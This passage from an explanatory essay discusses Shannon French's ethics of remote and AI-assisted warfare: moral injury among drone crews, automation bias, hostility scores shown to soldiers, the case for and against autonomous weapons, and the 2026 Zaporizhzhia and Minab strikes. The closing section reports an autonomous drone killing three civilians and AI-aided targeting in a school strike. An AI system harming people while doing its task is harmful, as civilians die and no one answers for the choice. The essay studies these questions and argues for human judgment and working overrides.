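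Close video may not always add to a crew's distress, either. Blair and House noticed that crews were sometimes less troubled by a strike the more they knew about the target. To explain this, they distinguish "tragic" enemies, such as ordinary soldiers fighting for their country, from "malicious" ones, such as Islamic State leaders who had raped and beheaded captives. Learning more about a tragic enemy makes killing him harder, while learning more about a malicious one increases the strain at first and then reduces it as the crew comes to agree that someone has to stop him. Blair and House think the danger of moral injury is greatest when a crew can plainly see a human being but doesn't know why he has to die.

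Their remedy is to tell crews as much as possible about their targets and teach them to reason about the ethics of a strike. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, units can now request talks on the psychology of killing that cover just war theory and the reasons for strikes, though the Air Force doesn't require them. French would presumably welcome this. She would find it harder to accept Blair and House's picture of the crew member as a "monster slayer", because she and Jack warn that seeing enemies as beasts clouds judgment. A crew also relies on what others tell it about the target, and if that information is wrong, the crew will have come to accept the killing of the wrong man as justified.

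Blair and House offer no sample or rates, so their theory remains an informed guess. Enemark says his own argument aims "to highlight (rather than measure)" the risk of moral injury. He gives three reasons to take that risk seriously: the close video, the daily return to family life, and the fact that drone operators kill without putting themselves in danger.

### Honour without risk

Many soldiers have believed that they are allowed to kill because they risk being killed themselves. General François Lecointre, then head of France's armed forces, said that a soldier's willingness to sacrifice his own life makes the duty to kill "morally bearable". Florian Morilhat, an air force officer, answered that the aim is to win while protecting one's own people, and that anything that keeps them out of danger is welcome. According to Vilmer, misgivings like Lecointre's help explain why France took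 so long to arm its drones and why it placed their crews in the war zone.

Some operators feel that it is wrong to kill without facing risk themselves. Brandon Bryant, an American sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, helped track five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan. His crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them, which Bryant later called "cowardly murder". When an interviewer asked about PTSD, he said his problem was "more moral injury". The feeling predates drones. Enemark also quotes a First World War sniper who gave up shooting men who posed no threat to him at the time, and describes the misgivings of American pilots who attacked Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in 1991.

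Enemark thinks the risk of moral injury is greater when a crew hunts a particular person far from any battle than when it defends troops under fire. Blair and House describe the crew's situation as "kill or someone else will be killed". That description fits the defense of a patrol under attack, but when the target is a financier or a propagandist, it is harder to show whose life the strike will save.

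The warrior's code French describes does not require warriors to be in danger. Enemark cites French as a supporter of what he calls the "shield approach" to military ethics, which protects the humanity of those who fight. A drone crew that waits for a child to walk away before firing follows such a code as fully as an infantryman who does the same. A drone seems acceptable by the test in the closing chapter of *The Code of the Warrior* as long as its crew can still judge the target and hold fire.

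Bryant's case is difficult for this view. If the five men were enemy fighters, the principle of distinction allowed the attack, whether they were awake or asleep. He still judged himself a murderer, so knowing the rules had not protected him. French might say that he needed to better understand the line between killing in war and murder. Many soldiers' sense of honour may also include a demand for courage that rules about targets can't satisfy.

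French returned to the subject with Sisk and Bass in a 2018 chapter, "Drones, Honor, and Fragmented Sovereignty". The philosopher Matthew Beard has argued for a new honour code for people who kill without risk. Joseph Chapa, an ethicist and former Predator pilot, has argued with Blair that using strikes to win personal glory can damage the soul, though crews may properly celebrate skill and what the team has achieved. This principle could form part of such a code, and because it depends on why people kill, it can apply to someone in no danger. Chapa also supplied one of Blair and House's hardest cases. A pilot who was also a parent waited hours for a targeted father to move far enough from his child, then carried out the strike without injuring the child. The child then walked over and tried to put the pieces of his father's body back together. The pilot, who had shown as much restraint as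 anyone could expect, still asked for another crew to take over.

Officers well above the drone crews authorise their strikes. French discussed accountability in remote warfare on the public radio programme *On Shifting Ground* in February 2023. Case Western Reserve University's summary of the interview, *Philosophy's Shannon French outlines accountability in age of remote warfare* (2023), says that she stressed the importance of civilian oversight of military action. That fits her view that leaders who abandon the code leave their troops exposed to moral injury. A sensor operator in Nevada usually can't check for himself why a man is on a target list, so he has to trust the people who chose the target, and oversight gives him some reason to do so.

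## How AI changes the decision to kill, and what French asks of designers and commanders

When software helps choose targets, the people who fire have to trust a machine as well as their superiors. French worries that they will trust it too much. Her 2022 chapter *War and Technology* starts with systems that only advise and leaves autonomous weapons until near the end, because scholars had already written so much about them.

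### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own or another person's judgment. French takes her main evidence from a review by M.L. Cummings of MIT. In one study that Cummings describes, commercial pilots used a flight-planning tool that sometimes recommended poor routes. The pilots could explore alternatives, but when the problem was uncertain, 40% of them reasoned less or not at all and deferred to wrong advice. In a second experiment, pilots had to replan a military flight in the air. Software weighed threats, fuel and time to the target, then offered a single "optimal" route. A person could always have improved the route significantly, but the pilots tended to accept it without question.

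In both experiments, pilots were planning routes, and their bad choices didn't kill anyone. A soldier deciding whether to kill might think harder than these pilots did, or might rely on the software even more out of fear and lack of time. Cummings expected time pressure to be a problem, and advised against high levels of automation in military command and control. French also cites a 2021 study in which senior medical staff mostly trusted their own judgment over an AI's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to it. She suggests that differences in rank and experience could either reduce or worsen automation bias in an army.

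French's example of what human judgment can add comes from Somalia in 1992. Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine commanding a tank unit, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His superiors on the radio and the men around him were shouting for him to attack, but something made him hesitate, and he refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out and ran home. The enemy had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them.

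French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if an AI system had also been firmly identifying the tanks as urgent targets. The system would have been right that they were tanks but wrong about who was inside. Campbell had no data on that either, only a sense that something was wrong. People retell this story because his hesitation turned out well, but if enemy crews had been in those tanks, it could have got his own men killed. A different kind of system might have helped him, for example by showing that the engines were cold.

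### A 59% chance of being hostile

French's objection to some of these systems is easiest to see in an example from a 2020 article on military AI by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson, published on the website War on the Rocks. An app warns a soldier that three men are approaching from a kilometre away. Based on their location, activity and appearance, it estimates a 59% chance that they are hostile. It then offers the soldier the choice to investigate further, hand the men off to a drone, or coordinate a strike.

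If the rating is accurate, 59 of every 100 groups that receive it are hostile and 41 are not. With three men in each group, a soldier who had all 100 groups killed would kill 123 people who were not hostile. This assumes the men in a group are either all hostile or all harmless. If the 59% applied to each man independently, all three would be hostile about 21% of the time (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59).

Eichler and Thompson recognise that a soldier might read "59%" as "hostile" and open fire. They propose teaching soldiers more about statistics and algorithms. An experiment French describes elsewhere in the chapter suggests this may not be enough. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled almost any animal in front of snow a wolf. The graduate students who judged its results had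 taken at least one course in machine learning, but French says far too many of them trusted it until the researchers explained the pattern.

French thinks Eichler and Thompson miss the more important problem, which is the label itself. She sees an ethical difference between giving soldiers information to judge for themselves whether someone is hostile and labelling that person hostile or harmless, even with a percentage attached. In practice, the label can also lead a soldier to count the same evidence twice. He sees the 59%, looks at the men, thinks they do look suspicious and becomes more confident, although the software has already counted their appearance.

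Removing the label has drawbacks too. A rating of 3% might stop a nervous soldier from shooting a farmer, and someone still has to decide which facts appear on the screen. French also wants systems that nudge troops towards assuming a person is a noncombatant, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on all verdicts. She could reasonably ask for facts that count against an attack, such as children nearby, without a score. Researchers could test which display leads to fewer wrongful shootings, but French cites no such comparison.

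### Would delegation spare soldiers moral injury?

French and Sara Gaines both doubt that AI would spare combat medics moral injury by making their worst decisions for them, though French allows that it could in theory. In her paper on combat medics, Gaines imagined an AI system that tells them which casualties to treat first. This case is about saving lives, but the same hope of preventing moral injury might make it seem kinder to let a machine decide whether to kill.

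Gaines's medic may disagree with the system's choice and still feel bound to the casualty it ranked last. Even a medic who considers the system accurate can suffer survivor guilt, which often includes a feeling that a different decision was possible when none was. French adds that medics might keep wondering whether they should have overridden the machine. The power to override could therefore give a medic something new to regret, whether or not he used it. These are good reasons to doubt that the problem would disappear, though medics could still be better off with the system than without it. Neither French nor Gaines had a trial to draw on, because neither thought a usable system was close.

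The same question arises for autonomous weapons, where the operator doesn't choose the particular victim. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, thinks that if such weapons bore the burden of killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury". Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and think it is ethically imperative to use them in place of people for this reason. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, disagrees with both in *Conscientious Centaurs*, which discusses teams of people and autonomous weapons that fight together. He thinks the people may become "enmeshed" with the machines and feel responsible for what the machines do, especially if one breaks the laws of war.

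Alexander draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that a person and a tool act as a single unit, like a chimpanzee using a stick to reach a banana. Alexander's comparison with military command is easier to accept. A company commander can't control what each Marine does, but if one of them commits a crime, the commander may feel the moral burden and sometimes bears legal responsibility too. The operator of an autonomous weapon could be in a similar position, or a worse one, because a machine can't share the blame as a Marine can. Alexander calls his article a "theoretical exploration" and doesn't measure anything. Drone crews can suffer for killing remotely, but they choose to fire, so we can't infer from their experience how people would feel about a machine's choice.

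### Robots that obey the law

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known ethical case for autonomous weapons. He thinks robots could follow the laws of war better than people do. He cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about these laws, and argues that fear and rage can overwhelm people in combat. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he calls it "unrealistic" to expect normal human beings to follow the laws amid the horror of battle, even after training.

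French replies that this is hard to test because Arkin compares real, imperfect soldiers with theoretical future robots. She says violations are the exception in regular, well-disciplined units, and that better training and leadership can make them rarer. But she also says tragic mistakes, including attacks on one's own side, are more common than deliberate war crimes. A supporter of Arkin could emphasize those mistakes. A robot can wait for a better look because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it.

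Campbell's story is a problem for Arkin because a robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly, knowing only what Campbell knew, could have killed the children. The enemy tanks seemed about to fire on American troops, so those laws would probably have allowed an attack. French thinks critics of the military pay too little attention to soldiers who show this kind of restraint, sometimes at great risk to themselves.

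Her other objection concerns responsibility and draws on the political theorist Elke Schwarz. In a 2018 article, Schwarz argued that a "moral vacuum" arises when technology is used to determine that some harm is permissible and nobody is responsible for that judgment. Her example is a signature strike, in which algorithms analyse someone's pattern of life for signs of terrorism and the result determines whether he should die. It is often impossible to check whether the algorithms were right. A drone crew may still carry out the strike, so a moral vacuum can arise even with a human in the loop.

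A court or a commander could hold to account the people who build these systems, buy them and order their use, but Schwarz worries that each of them can blame someone else or the software. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and argues that it means answering to other people as human beings. She complains that work on "responsible AI" centres on legal compliance, even though an attack can be lawful without being ethical. For the same reason, better design alone may not solve French's problem.

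### Which arguments survive better machines

French wrote the chapter when AI was much weaker than it is now, and she consulted some of its sources in August 2021. She wrote that AI was nowhere near human-like general intelligence and might not live up to its sales pitches for decades, if ever. Some of her evidence was older. In 2017, MIT students made Google's image software mistake a cat for guacamole and a turtle for a rifle. In 2008, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that a robot's sensors could identify something as human but reveal little else about it.

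French's picture of what machines can recognise is now out of date, and so is her timescale. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes V2U drones that select targets independently on the battlefield. Recognising a vehicle is still easier than working out whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, because the answer can depend on what he intends. An enemy who learns how a system works will try to fool it, as French warned, and troops who trust the system may be slow to notice.

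Automation bias could become a bigger problem as machines improve. Someone who has watched a system get 99 targets right has good reason to trust it on the hundredth, and little practice at catching its mistakes. But deferring to a machine is a mistake only if the machine is less reliable than the person thinks. If software killed fewer civilians than the people overriding it, French's insistence on human control would lead to more civilian deaths. Her argument about responsibility would still hold, since a more accurate machine still can't be held responsible for a death, but she would have to say how many extra deaths it justifies, and the chapter gives no figure.

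### What French asks for

French wants software to give troops information and let them judge whether someone is hostile. If the software influences that judgment, it should lean towards treating people as noncombatants. She thinks this could spare troops some moral injury as well as save civilians.

She also wants overrides that work. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots could not take back manual control when the automated system went wrong. French regards that as a design choice with ethical consequences, and calls it unacceptable for a military system to lock people out like this. Overrides also depend on the commander, because soldiers won't use them if they expect to be punished for disagreeing with the software. French asks what "healthy dissent" would look like once AI is involved in decisions. One answer appears in her own work, where a commander told his pilots to carry out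 the mission "unless it doesn't look right".

French wants militaries to test systems thoroughly for ethical, legal and safety problems before using them. She thinks the US military tends to treat every new technology as an urgent upgrade, citing the unreliable M-16 rifles it gave troops in Vietnam. She is encouraged that DARPA increasingly requires continuing ethical and legal review. She also doubts that the first side to field a new technology always gains by it, since the second sometimes does better.

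Testers should look at the kinds of mistakes a system makes as well as how many. French would reject a triage system that made fewer mistakes than medics if it consistently underestimated the chances of one race or gender. She gives an example from her child's summer camp, which offered parents a photo service with facial recognition. Of the six photos it identified as showing her child, four did, one showed a child who looked nothing like hers, and one had no children in it. She found her child in 61 photos herself, and could tell from some of them that the girl was unwell. French calls this unscientific, but it illustrates how a machine can make a mistake that no reasonable person would.

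Finally, a person must decide who lives and who dies. French and Lisa Lindsay wrote a separate chapter on what they call an "option-generator model" for military AI. Judging by the name, the software would list possible courses of action and leave the choice to a person. French's 2022 chapter gives a simple example of this kind of help, a routing system that offers a commander several ways through unfamiliar terrain. French and Lindsay also hold that people who use AI must check that it works, just as infantry check their weapons.

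Offering several options should be safer than offering the single "optimal" route that pilots accepted so readily, because the user has to compare them. But an option generator could still steer a tired soldier almost as strongly as a recommendation, depending on which options it lists and in what order. The 59% alert, for example, offers three choices. None of them is to leave the men alone, and two bring the men closer to a strike.

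### Two strikes in 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported the case for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. According to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), they found that the drones in the attack had minicomputers and cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it selects a final target, such as propane tanks, by itself. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the article doesn't show that of the drone that killed the three people.

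It is also unclear why the drone exploded where it did. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, says that it miscalculated its flight path and that the three civilians were not its target. He calls this the first reported use of an autonomous weapon against civilians. Autonomous weapons may have killed soldiers earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, somebody chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, even though nobody chose to kill those three people. Responsibility for that choice is easy to assign, regardless of why the drone exploded where it did.

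The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, bears more directly on French's worries about advice. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

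Accounts of Maven's part in the error differ. Moffett writes that the school was still marked as part of a military compound, though it had been separated from the compound years earlier, and that officials blamed the outdated data, not the technology. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Lawmakers had demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether people deferred to the software or would have made the same mistake with a paper list.

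French's chapter predates both strikes, but some of her demands apply to Minab whichever account is right. Software that displayed the age of its information would have given whoever approved the target a reason to check it. That person would also have needed time to check. O'Connor reports that former officials believe the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.
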